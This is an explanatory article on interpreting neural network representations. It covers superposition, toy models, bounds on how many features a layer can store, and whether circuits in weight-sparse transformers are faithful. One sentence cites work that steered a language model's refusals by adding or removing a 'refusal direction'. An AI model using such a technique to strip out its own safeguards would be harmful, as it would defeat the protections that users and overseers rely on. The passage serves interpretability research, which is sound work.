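# Interpreting high-dimensional learned representations and splitting them into parts

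## What a learned representation is and what it means to split it

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a chain of simple steps called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, and that list is a representation of the input, also called an activation vector. Training adjusts the network's weights until the outputs are good enough, and the entries in the list get whatever meaning they have from this process rather than from a designer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network has learned, often by breaking its representations into parts that a person can name and check.

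The difficulty is older than today's models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 1986 in which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues discussed how a network can spread one concept over several units. A concept spread this way can't be identified from any single number.

### From an input to a vector

In its simplest form, a layer multiplies the incoming list by a table of weights, so that each outgoing number is a weighted sum of all the incoming ones. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each outgoing number separately. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The count of outgoing numbers is the width of the representation, written m and also called the embedding dimension or hidden dimension. Geometrically, a representation of width m is a point in a space with m axes.

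Transformers, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each. Barez and colleagues describe each layer as making two additions to that vector. An attention module adds information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) adds a transformation of the token's own vector. The running vector, called the residual stream, is therefore the initial embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. In OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019), the residual stream has 768 dimensions, while the inside of each MLP has 3,072. Because one model contains representations of different sizes, any description of splitting a representation has to specify where in the model that representation is.

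The obvious way to interpret a vector is one coordinate at a time, by collecting the inputs that make that coordinate large and looking for what they have in common. This sometimes works. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) mentions the curve detectors in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, but adds that neurons this easy to interpret seem rare in large language models. More often the inputs have nothing obvious in common. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes a neuron that is active both for images of cats and for images of cars. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while a neuron that responds to only one thing is called monosemantic.

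In some representations, we have no reason to expect individual coordinates to be meaningful. Elhage and colleagues give the example of multiplying every word embedding by an invertible matrix and the weights that follow by its inverse. The model still computes exactly the same function, but every coordinate has changed, so the original axes were arbitrary. Inside an MLP block, the axes are not arbitrary because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. This gives the space a privileged basis, and many researchers use "neuron" only for coordinates in such a basis. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with the axes, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

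### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as "this text is in French". The term is hard to define precisely. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which seems wrong because it would include "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which would exclude a chemical regularity that a protein-folding network might have found before any chemist did. They tentatively settled on the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular. Disputes over whether a method has found a model's features are therefore partly disputes over what "feature" means.

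Most methods start from the linear representation hypothesis, on which each feature corresponds to a direction in the space and a representation is approximately a weighted sum of directions:

h ≈ x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

The vector h has m entries, n is the number of features, wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and xᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. The feature strengths can be complicated functions of the input, but the vector is just the sum of the feature directions weighted by those strengths. A well-known example is arithmetic on word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Another reason to expect this format is that the next layer begins with a weighted sum, which can pick out a direction in a single step.

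The direction along which a network writes a feature is not always the best direction for reading it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) calls the writing directions representation vectors and the reading directions probe vectors. Suppose a network writes feature 1 along w₁ = (1, 0) and feature 2 along w₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Reading feature 1 by taking the dot product with w₁ also picks up 0.6 times the value of feature 2, because the two vectors are not orthogonal. The probe vector (1, −0.75) avoids this, because its dot product with w₁ is 1 and its dot product with w₂ is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

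The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis covers all features, while the weak form covers only some. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges the strong form almost certainly false for transformer language models, but accepts that directions approximate some human-interpretable features well. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists exceptions, including days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, so the natural part in that case is a subspace, a group of directions treated together.

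Their survey also shows how much results depend on the choice of feature. A linear probe is a simple classifier, trained with labels, that reads a named property from activations. Researchers trained such probes on a network that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. The probes were only 62–75% accurate when the labels were "white" and "black", but reached 99% when the labels were "my piece" and "your piece". Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis can be tested only for a named model, layer, feature and dataset. That seems right, and it means that success with one feature is rather weak evidence that the hypothesis holds for another.

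### Two causes of polysemantic neurons

A representation with two neurons can encode two features, such as "the text is in French" and "the text mentions a dog". In the simplest arrangement, the French feature lies along (1, 0) and the dog feature along (0, 1), so each neuron represents one feature.

Rotating everything by 45 degrees moves French to (0.71, 0.71) and dog to (−0.71, 0.71). The second neuron now rises for both features, and the first rises for French and falls for dog, so both neurons look polysemantic. But the two directions are still at right angles, so projecting onto (0.71, 0.71) gives the strength of French without any contribution from dog. Rotating back lines up each feature with a single neuron again. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use this pair of pictures to make the point that polysemantic neurons can result from the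 coordinate system alone.

Superposition differs in that there are more features than dimensions. For example, five features could share the same plane, with their directions spaced 72 degrees apart. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, so overlap is unavoidable. If French alone is active at strength 1, reading along its two neighbours gives 0.31 and reading along the other two directions gives −0.81, even though those four features are absent. These false readings are called interference. Rotation cannot remove them because it leaves all the angles unchanged. Choosing a better reading direction doesn't help much either, because it can be at right angles to only one of the four competing features, and the other three still interfere.

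Shi and colleagues add a second condition for superposition, which is that a single decoder must be able to recover every feature to within a stated error. Overlapping directions alone do not qualify. Recovery is possible when few features are active at once and the decoder has a nonlinear step that removes small false readings. The number of features that fit depends on both how few are active and the nonlinear step.

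If the cause is a rotation, finding the right set of m axes is enough. If the cause is superposition, there are more than m directions to find, so researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

We cannot tell what made neurons polysemantic just by observing that they are. Bereska and Gavves list a third possible cause, which is that noise during training, such as randomly switching off neurons, spreads one feature redundantly over several of them. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough of them for all the features, and they note that dictionary methods can return interpretable directions even without superposition.

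### Entropy, mutual information and total correlation

The usual measures of how separate the parts of a vector are come from information theory. The entropy of a variable X is its average uncertainty, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit using a base-2 logarithm, or about 0.69 nats using a natural logarithm. The mutual information between X and Y is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other on average, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the entropy of X that remains once Y is known. Mutual information is zero if and only if X and Y are independent.

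For two standard Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²). This is about 0.005 nats at a correlation of 0.1 and about 0.83 nats at 0.9, so this ninefold increase in correlation raises the mutual information roughly 165-fold. Outside the Gaussian case, correlation can be zero even when the variables are dependent. For example, if X is a standard Gaussian, X and X² have zero correlation, although X completely determines X².

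Total correlation extends mutual information to many variables. It is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy, and it is zero only when the variables are jointly independent. Variables can be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent. For example, if two fair coins are tossed and a third variable records whether they match, any two of the three variables are independent, so every pairwise mutual information is zero. But any two determine the third, so the total correlation is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. In practice, both measures are hard to compute for long vectors because they depend on the full joint distribution, so methods that use them rely on estimates or bounds.

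### Why every split needs an added assumption

The data alone do not determine how a representation splits into parts. A representation can be written as h = Wx, where the columns of W are the directions and x contains their strengths. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that replacing W with WB and x with B⁻¹x gives exactly the same h for any invertible matrix B. Infinitely many splits therefore reconstruct the data equally well, and most are useless to a reader. To choose among them, existing methods rely on four assumptions, alone or combined.

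Independence is the assumption that knowing one part gives no information about the others, so the best split has low mutual information or total correlation. This criterion cannot find the axes when the parts are two independent standard Gaussians, because they stay independent under every rotation. Real properties are also rarely independent. For example, a text in French is more likely than average to mention Paris.

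A second approach assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few parts are active on any one input. In the two-neuron example, a French text has the code (1, 0) on the clean axes, whose absolute values sum to 1. On axes turned by 45 degrees, both entries have size 0.71 and the sum is 1.41, so a penalty on that sum is lower on the clean axes. Yao and colleagues show that such a penalty narrows the freedom in B to reordering the parts and flipping their signs. This result concerns the symmetry of the penalty and does not show that the network uses the code with the lowest penalty.

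Mutual exclusion is the assumption that certain parts never occur together. Bereska and Gavves, following Engels and colleagues, count a pattern as reducible if it separates into independent patterns or is a mixture of patterns that never co-occur. These two grounds for splitting can conflict. If half of all inputs are prose and the other half are computer code, then knowing whether an input is prose tells you whether it is code. The two properties share 0.69 nats of information, the most that two yes-or-no variables can share, so a method that splits patterns by independence would keep them together. The conflict is weaker when the properties are rare. Two properties that each occur on one input in a hundred, and never together, share only about 0.0001 nats.

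A representation can also be split to match named concepts, using labels instead of a statistical criterion. For example, someone labels which inputs are in French, and a probe or a labelled training signal links part of the representation to that label. That part's meaning is clear from the outset, but the method can find only concepts that somebody thought to name.

### What "interpretable" can claim

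Once a method returns a part, such as a direction that seems to represent French, people make claims about it that vary considerably in strength. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim, but four are enough for most purposes.

The weakest claim is that a property can be read out of a representation, and the Othello probes support a claim of this kind. This does not show that the network uses the property, and Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often conflates the two. A failed linear probe is also only weak evidence that the property is absent, because a nonlinear decoder may still recover it.

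A stronger claim is that the directions themselves have been identified, up to order, sign and scale. Accurate readout does not establish this, because many different sets of directions can allow it. An experimenter can compare the result with the true directions in a toy model, but must rely on indirect evidence in a trained language model, where the true directions are unknown.

The next claim is that changing the part changes behaviour as predicted. For example, Arditi and colleagues found a direction linked to a language model's refusal of requests, and could steer refusals by adding or removing the direction. Barez and colleagues caution that such a result does not show that the direction is the only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

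The claim that the parts explain the computation requires the most evidence. Shi and colleagues require the explanation to predict how interventions it was not fitted to will affect both the network's internals and its output. Replacing the original vector with a reconstruction and getting the same output is not enough, because the reconstruction can preserve the output without reproducing how the network computed it. They also warn against assuming that a claim at one level implies the claims at the levels below it. For example, a vector can reliably change behaviour without being one of the directions the network uses.

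## How many features fit in a layer: the toy models of superposition

A network does not have to store all five features in a plane. It could give two of them perpendicular directions and ignore the other three, which would avoid interference. Elhage and colleagues studied when training produces each arrangement. They used networks small enough to inspect every weight, and synthetic data whose features they had chosen, so they could count the features a layer stored.

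### Squeezing features through a narrow layer

The input to the toy model is a list x of n feature values. Each value is zero with some fixed probability, the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W has m rows and n columns, and column i is the direction wᵢ along which the network stores feature i. The network uses the same weights to recover the features. Its estimate of feature i, x′ᵢ, is the dot product of h with wᵢ plus a trained constant bᵢ (the bias), with negative results set to zero by a ReLU. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, with each feature's squared error multiplied by an importance weight Iᵢ. Elhage and colleagues varied sparsity and importance, and trained a version without the ReLU for comparison.

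With two dimensions for five features of unequal importance, the network stored more features as sparsity increased. When every feature was always on, it stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. In a larger model (n = 20, m = 5), superposition began among the less important features and reached the most important ones only as sparsity increased further. The version without a ReLU always stored just the m most important features.

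The loss explains this difference. For the version without a ReLU, it is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wⱼ · wᵢ)²

The first sum falls as the network stores more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. Without a ReLU, storing more than m features never gives a net benefit. With a ReLU, if only feature i is on, at full strength, its interference with feature j becomes ReLU(wⱼ · wᵢ + bⱼ)². If the bias isn't positive, this is zero whenever the overlap is negative, so antipodal pairs add no interference on such inputs. Inputs with at most one active feature dominate the average loss when features are very sparse.

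The pentagon also has positive overlaps of 0.31 between neighbours. A bias of −0.31 cancels the false readings from a single active feature, but lowers a true reading of 1 to 0.69. Longer direction vectors and a proportionally larger bias can restore that reading to 1, but any feature value below 0.31 still reads as zero.

To see how abrupt the changes are, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying the second feature's relative importance from 0.1 to 10. The networks either ignored the second feature, stored both in superposition, or gave the second the whole dimension and dropped the first, and the boundaries between these outcomes were sharp. Their calculations for three candidate solutions gave similar boundaries, which are sharp because the best solution changes where two loss curves cross. Shi and colleagues describe a later exact calculation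 by Tom McGrath, for the version without a bias, that found a regime at low sparsity that these candidates miss. In that regime, both features have weights near 0.71 with the same sign, so the single hidden value mixes them together.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through a version of this case that fits on one page. Two features, f₁ and f₂, are each on (1) with probability p and off (0) otherwise, independently of each other. The network stores f₁ as +1 and f₂ as −1, so the whole representation is the single number h = f₁ − f₂. The ReLU readout is ReLU(h) for f₁ and ReLU(−h) for f₂. The best linear readout of f₁ is p + h/2. For p = 0.05, the four possible inputs give:

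| f₁, f₂ | Probability | h | ReLU readings of f₁, f₂ | Best linear reading of f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.9025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.05 |
| 1, 0 | 0.0475 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.55 |
| 0, 1 | 0.0475 | −1 | 0, 1 | −0.45 |
| 1, 1 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.05 |

The standard score for such a readout is R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the feature. A perfect readout scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The ReLU readout is wrong only when both features are on, which happens with probability p², and its squared error is then 1. The variance of each feature is p(1 − p), so

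R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is about 0.95 at p = 0.05 and approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

For the best linear readout, R² is the squared correlation between f₁ and h. Their covariance is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so R² is exactly 0.5 for every p. Greater sparsity doesn't raise R², because f₂ contributes as much variance to h as f₁ does. The feature can still be present despite the low score. In the table, a threshold of 0.3 on the linear reading would detect f₁ whenever f₂ is off.

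When both features are on, h is 0, just as when both are off, so no readout can tell these inputs apart. At p = 0.05, both features are on in only one input in 400, but that is one in 20 of the inputs where f₁ is on. If f₂ were on in 40% of the inputs where f₁ is on, the network would miss f₁ in 40% of them. Two features that are never on together could share the line without error.

Sharing still gives a smaller error when features are rare. Storing f₁ perfectly and always reading f₂ as 0 gives a total squared error of p, while the shared line gives 2p², which is smaller whenever p is below 1/2. At p = 0.05, the errors are 0.05 and 0.005. A slightly fairer comparison would read f₂ as its average value p instead of 0. The error without sharing is then p(1 − p), and sharing gives a smaller error only when p is below 1/3.

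The same thing happens with three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, where the overlap between any two is −0.5. If one feature is on, the ReLU removes the false readings of the other two and recovery is exact. If two are on at strength 1, each reads as 0.5. If all three are on equally, their directions sum to zero, and the result is the same as if none were on.

### How small the overlaps can be

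Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room for directions that are almost perpendicular. The Welch bound gives a floor on the largest overlap. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with n greater than m, at least one pair must satisfy

|wᵢ · wⱼ| ≥ √((n − m)/(m(n − 1)))

With n = 10,000 features and a width of m = 1,000, this is √(9,000/(1,000 × 9,999)), or about 0.03, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 88 degrees. So even with ten features per dimension, any two of them need not overlap much.

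The bound hardly changes as the number of features grows. It approaches 1/√m when n is much larger than m, so a million features in the same 1,000 dimensions raise it only to 0.032. But a million features can't reach the bound. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), by Liu, Liu and Gore, points out that every pair can have the minimum overlap only if n is at most m(m + 1)/2, which is about 500,000 here.

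Directions picked at random have fairly small overlaps. A tail bound in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* implies that, with 99% probability, every pair among 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions has an overlap below about 0.21. Typical overlaps are much smaller, around 0.03.

Small pairwise overlaps don't guarantee an accurate reading, because interference adds up. Suppose 20 other features are on at full strength and each overlaps with the feature being read by 0.03. If all the contributions have the same sign, they sum to 0.6, which could easily be mistaken for a real feature. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and the typical error is 0.03 × √20, or about 0.13. The width a layer needs therefore depends a lot on whether its readout must be accurate even when the contributions all have the same sign.

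### Why the width needed depends on the reader

Suppose we want one fixed linear map to read all n features to within an error ε, on every input with at most k active features. If no overlap exceeds ε/k, the total interference from the active features stays within ε even when every contribution has the same sign. Overlaps in a layer of width m are around 1/√m, so this requires m to grow as k². *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that a width of order k² log n is enough. The required width grows only logarithmically with n, so for fixed k, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width.

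The harder part of that work is proving that no linear scheme does much better. The proof uses an n-by-n table whose entry in row i and column j is how strongly the probe for feature i responds to feature j. For accurate reading, the diagonal entries must be near 1 and the others near 0. The table's rank is at most m because the signals pass through m dimensions, but a theorem by Noga Alon implies that a table this close to the identity must have high rank. If m is too small, every large enough group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. A result from graph theory then implies that some feature has at least 2k such interferers. At least k of them push its reading in the same direction, so an input with those k active can produce an error above ε. Therefore m must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(n/k), for n large enough relative to k.

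The lower bound still holds if the probe has a bias and a ReLU. This is consistent with the two-feature example because R² averages over inputs, so a rare failure barely affects it, whereas the lower bound is for readouts that must be right on every permitted input.

A more elaborate reader needs far less width. Basis pursuit, a method from compressed sensing, finds the feature list with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the observed h. With suitable directions, it exactly recovers every list with at most k active features at a width of order k log(n/k). Doubling k then roughly doubles the required width, whereas it nearly quadruples the width a linear reader needs. However, basis pursuit solves an optimisation problem for each input, while the next layer of a network starts with a single weighted sum.

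The quadratic width requirement also comes from requiring the readout to work on every input. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, uses random directions and one set of k active features fixed in advance, and requires a linear readout to work only with high probability. Without noise, a width of (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ) is enough, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. This width grows only linearly with k, because random interference mostly cancels.

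| Reader | Inputs it must handle | Width that is enough, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Every input with at most k active features | k² log n |
| One linear map, random directions | A set of k features fixed in advance, with high probability | k log n |
| Basis pursuit | Every input with at most k active features | k log(n/k) |

The gap between the two linear guarantees is large at realistic sizes. For 10,000 features with 20 active at once, a permitted error of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, Vompa's formula gives a width of about 2,300. The constants in the worst-case construction give about 74,000, which is useless here because a layer of width 10,000 could give every feature its own dimension. The worst-case theorem shows how the required width grows, but I wouldn't use it to choose a layer's width.

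Vompa tested the predictions in simulations with random directions, running 40,000 trials per setting, and found that a Gaussian approximation closely matched the failure rate when failures were rare. A trained network may behave differently. Its directions are not random, and related features often occur together, so their interference may not cancel.

The usual encoder in a sparse autoencoder is one linear map followed by a simple nonlinear function, so Vompa groups it with the linear readers. The encoder could therefore miss features that the language model can recover over several layers.

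### Storing features and computing with them

So far the network has only had to preserve features it was given. A real layer also computes new ones, such as "this text is in French and mentions a dog". Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks can do some computation in superposition by training one to output the absolute values of more features than it had neurons. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies how far this extends. Its main example is a layer that receives many yes-or-no features and must output q new ones, each of which is on exactly when both inputs in a particular pair are on.

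Adler and Shavit derive their lower bound by counting. A single architecture must be able to perform any task in the family, depending on its weights. The q outputs can come in q! orders, so the weights must distinguish about q! tasks, which takes on the order of q log q bits. A layer of width m has about m² weights. If each weight carries a fixed number of bits and the network has a fixed number of layers, m must be at least of order √(q log q). They also construct a network that comes close to this bound, with a width of order √q log q, for inputs with at most two active features.

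A layer can store q sparse features with a width of only about log q, so the number it can store grows exponentially with its width. The number it can compute is much smaller. For a layer of width m, the limit is on the order of m²/log m, or roughly 100,000 features at a width of 1,000 if we ignore constants. A model that can store exponentially many features therefore can't necessarily use them all in one step.

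The limit applies to an architecture that must be able to perform every task in the family. A network specialised for one task can be smaller. Shi and colleagues cite a construction by Hänni and colleagues that makes all pairwise combinations readable at a width below this bound. The bound doesn't apply there because the list of outputs is fixed, so the weights needn't encode which task to perform.

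Shi and colleagues collect mixed evidence on whether ordinary training finds such solutions. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. The network beat a baseline that handled 50 features perfectly and dropped the others, which looked like computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the set-up had mixed the features linearly in the target. The advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing, although they reported single runs without error bars.

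Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network on the clean version of the task. With squared error, the network again handled only half the features. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, it spread each feature over 5 to 7 neurons and used each neuron for 10 to 12 features. So training can find shared computation, but in this task it did so only with a different loss function. I am wary of assuming that a language model computes in superposition just because it stores features that way.

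### Superposition and the loss of larger models

If interference limits how well a network performs, widening the network should reduce its loss in a predictable way. Liu and colleagues tested this in a version of the toy model where some features are much more common than others. They controlled superposition through weight decay, which normally shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. With strong weight decay, only the most frequent features kept directions of appreciable length. With negative weight decay, which pushes each direction's length towards 1, the network represented nearly all the features. This worked across a range of feature frequencies, so they could vary superposition without changing the data.

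When superposition was weak, the loss came mostly from features the network did not represent, so how fast it fell with the width m depended on how common those features were. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1) in the cleanest cases. For other frequency patterns, the loss may not follow a power law.

The result was simpler under strong superposition, where the network represented every feature and the remaining error came from overlaps. In a layer of width m, a typical overlap is about 1/√m. The loss squares the error, so it scales as 1/m, and doubling the width halves it. In models with 10,240 features, Liu and colleagues measured exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three quite different frequency patterns. The rule fails when frequencies fall off very steeply (α above about 1.5), because the loss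 then comes mainly from rare features that the network has crowded together.

They then looked at four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the language model head, the final table of weights that turns a representation into scores for the next token. The mean squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. After allowing for a part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size, they found that loss fell with width as a power law, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04.

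That is close to 1, and superposition is a reasonable explanation for it. But the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because random directions in m dimensions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. The measurement on the language model head would be about the same if training had arranged the tokens no better than chance. The measurement also uses tokens as a convenient stand-in for features, but a model presumably represents many things that are not single tokens, and we can learn little from the head about how the middle layers store them.

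The larger models were deeper as well as wider, so the fit can't isolate the effect of width. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the loss from processing in the layers may shrink at a similar rate to the loss from representation, which would fit the data but is an assumption. They also cite a different toy model that predicts the same 1/m decline because many parameters do the same job with independent noise, though they think it applies mainly to networks with excess capacity. Shi and colleagues suggest a more direct test: checking whether measured interference predicts how loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change. Until someone runs this test in language models, the exponent is consistent with the superposition account but doesn't establish it.

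### What extra width changes

Widening a layer can reduce interference among a fixed set of features, and the strong-superposition results suggest that it does so steadily. But a network may instead use the extra dimensions to store more features. Elhage and colleagues saw this in an experiment with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As long as there were many more features than dimensions, doubling the width doubled the number of features the network learned, so the number of dimensions per feature stayed the same. A wider model can therefore perform better with just as much superposition.

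A layer's coordinates may not be interpretable individually, even if the layer has a dimension for every feature. The toy model's output depends on the weights W only through WᵀW, and rotating the hidden space leaves WᵀW unchanged. The hidden layer therefore has no privileged basis, and training does not favor solutions in which each coordinate represents one feature.

A ReLU on the hidden layer removes this freedom, but Lecomte and colleagues still obtained polysemantic neurons in layers with more than enough neurons to give each feature its own. Shi and colleagues attribute this to random starting weights, which can leave one neuron responding to several features, and to noise or a sparsity penalty, which can then preserve that arrangement. Getting one feature per neuron requires some change to the architecture or training besides sufficient width, as in toy models that researchers have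 engineered to be monosemantic.

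## Making the network itself wider or sparser so that its neurons can be read

Researchers usually train a network for accuracy alone and try to interpret it afterwards. They can also change the architecture or the training so that single neurons are easier to read, which Barez and colleagues call interpretability by design. Such changes can make a network less accurate or make it need more compute to run.

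### A toy network with neurons to spare

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) built a toy network whose number of neurons they could vary without changing anything else. They generated lists of 512 features, each active with probability 1/64, so that about eight were active at once. A fixed random matrix compressed each list into 64 numbers, so the network's input was always in superposition. The network had to recover the original list from these numbers using a hidden layer of ReLU neurons, often 1,024 of them, which could either separate the features or stay polysemantic.

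To score a neuron, they switched on one feature at a time and divided the neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses to all 512 features. They counted the neuron as monosemantic if this ratio was above 0.999.

Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, so the loss alone did not favor the more readable networks. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features.

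The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which screened out weak interference, as the bias in the five-feature pentagon did. In one network, these neurons output zero until the feature's strength reached about 0.4. In another, whose features were four times rarer, the threshold was about 0.3 because interference was less common.

Jermyn and colleagues used this to steer training. They started the biases at about −1, low enough that no neuron fired. Because the gradient is zero when no neuron fires, they added a small weight decay that pulled the biases towards zero until neurons began to fire. They switched the decay off for the second half of training, so the finished network still minimised the ordinary loss. The networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, and their loss was similar to that of networks trained without the intervention.

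Even these networks kept some polysemantic neurons, about as many as there were input numbers (65 for 64 inputs, 33 for 32 and 130 for 128). These neurons made sense only as a group, which approximated a simple linear map that raised each output slightly in proportion to its feature's strength.

The effect of the negative starting bias on the loss depended on how many neurons there were for the 512 features:

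| Hidden neurons | Loss with a negative starting bias, compared with a zero starting bias |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | Indistinguishable |
| 256 to 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Lower |

Adding neurons reduced the loss until they outnumbered the features. After that, extra neurons mostly made the network more monosemantic. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively conclude that polysemanticity is a response to having too few neurons. But adding neurons did not help when too many features were active at once. With about 128 active features and 64 input numbers, almost no neurons were monosemantic.

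They also tried removing connections at random before training, because wide layers take a lot of computation. Even modest sparsity raised the loss so much that a dense layer using the same amount of computation did better.

### Holding most weights at zero

A random wiring pattern may remove connections that the network needs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead let training choose which connections to keep. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code, and after every training step they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the fraction kept, usually over the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The optimiser still computed updates for the zeroed weights, so a lost connection could return if its update was large enough.

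They also kept only about a quarter of the activations in most places inside each layer. They left one component dense, a table of how likely each token is to follow the previous one, so that the sparse weights didn't have to store these frequencies.

Sparse weights discourage the network from spreading a concept over many channels (coordinates of the residual stream), because a neuron needs only one weight to read a concept that lies along one channel, but ten to read precisely a concept spread over ten. Rotating the residual stream would also fill the weight matrices with non-zero entries, so its axes are not arbitrary, unlike those of an ordinary transformer.

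To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task they looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the model that could still do the task. A pruning algorithm learned which neurons, attention channels, and individual reads and writes of residual channels to switch off, and fixed each of these at its average activation. The size of a circuit is the number of non-zero weights connecting the remaining parts.

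At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with comparable pretraining loss. Deleting only a circuit's parts from the full model severely damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The string-closing circuit has only nine connections. One early neuron activates for either kind of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

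A circuit for closing nested lists gave a stronger test because it led to a prediction about new inputs. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. A long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar capability.

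### Whether the small circuits are the real ones

The pruning algorithm looks for the smallest set of parts that can do a task, but the full model may do the task differently. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) replicated the main results but presented evidence that the circuits do not reflect the model's true computations.

Gao and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They replaced irrelevant parts only with their average values. A stricter standard, called causal scrubbing, requires that an irrelevant part be replaceable by any value it takes on ordinary text, and this was much harder to meet in their early experiments. The bracket circuit is better supported than most because a prediction based on it held in the unpruned model. The 16-fold figure has no comparable support, since it depends on the pruning procedure throughout.

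Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing any tasks. They set non-zero weights in MLP layers to zero one at a time and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed short rules for when each weight matters, such as when the previous token is a quotation mark and the current one consists of letters.

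A good rule identifies the positions where restoring a deleted weight undoes most of the increase in loss, while restoring it only elsewhere undoes little. Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, restoring it only where the rule applies removes 0.0009 of that increase, and restoring it only elsewhere removes 0.0001. The positions where the rule applies then account for 90% of the effect and the rest for 10%, so the score is 0.9, the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim required a rule to score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of all positions. They then tested the rule on text they had not used to choose it.

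| Model | Pass on the original text | Pass on one new sample | Pass reliably across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

On the original text, 12% of the weights in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model, seemed to have an explanation, but almost none of those explanations held on the new text. The sparse models kept their advantage on the new text, and among weights with a large effect on the loss, a single rule reliably explained about a quarter. But most non-zero weights in the best model still had no reliable explanation. A rule for when a weight matters also doesn't explain what the weight does in those cases.

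### The price of sparse weights

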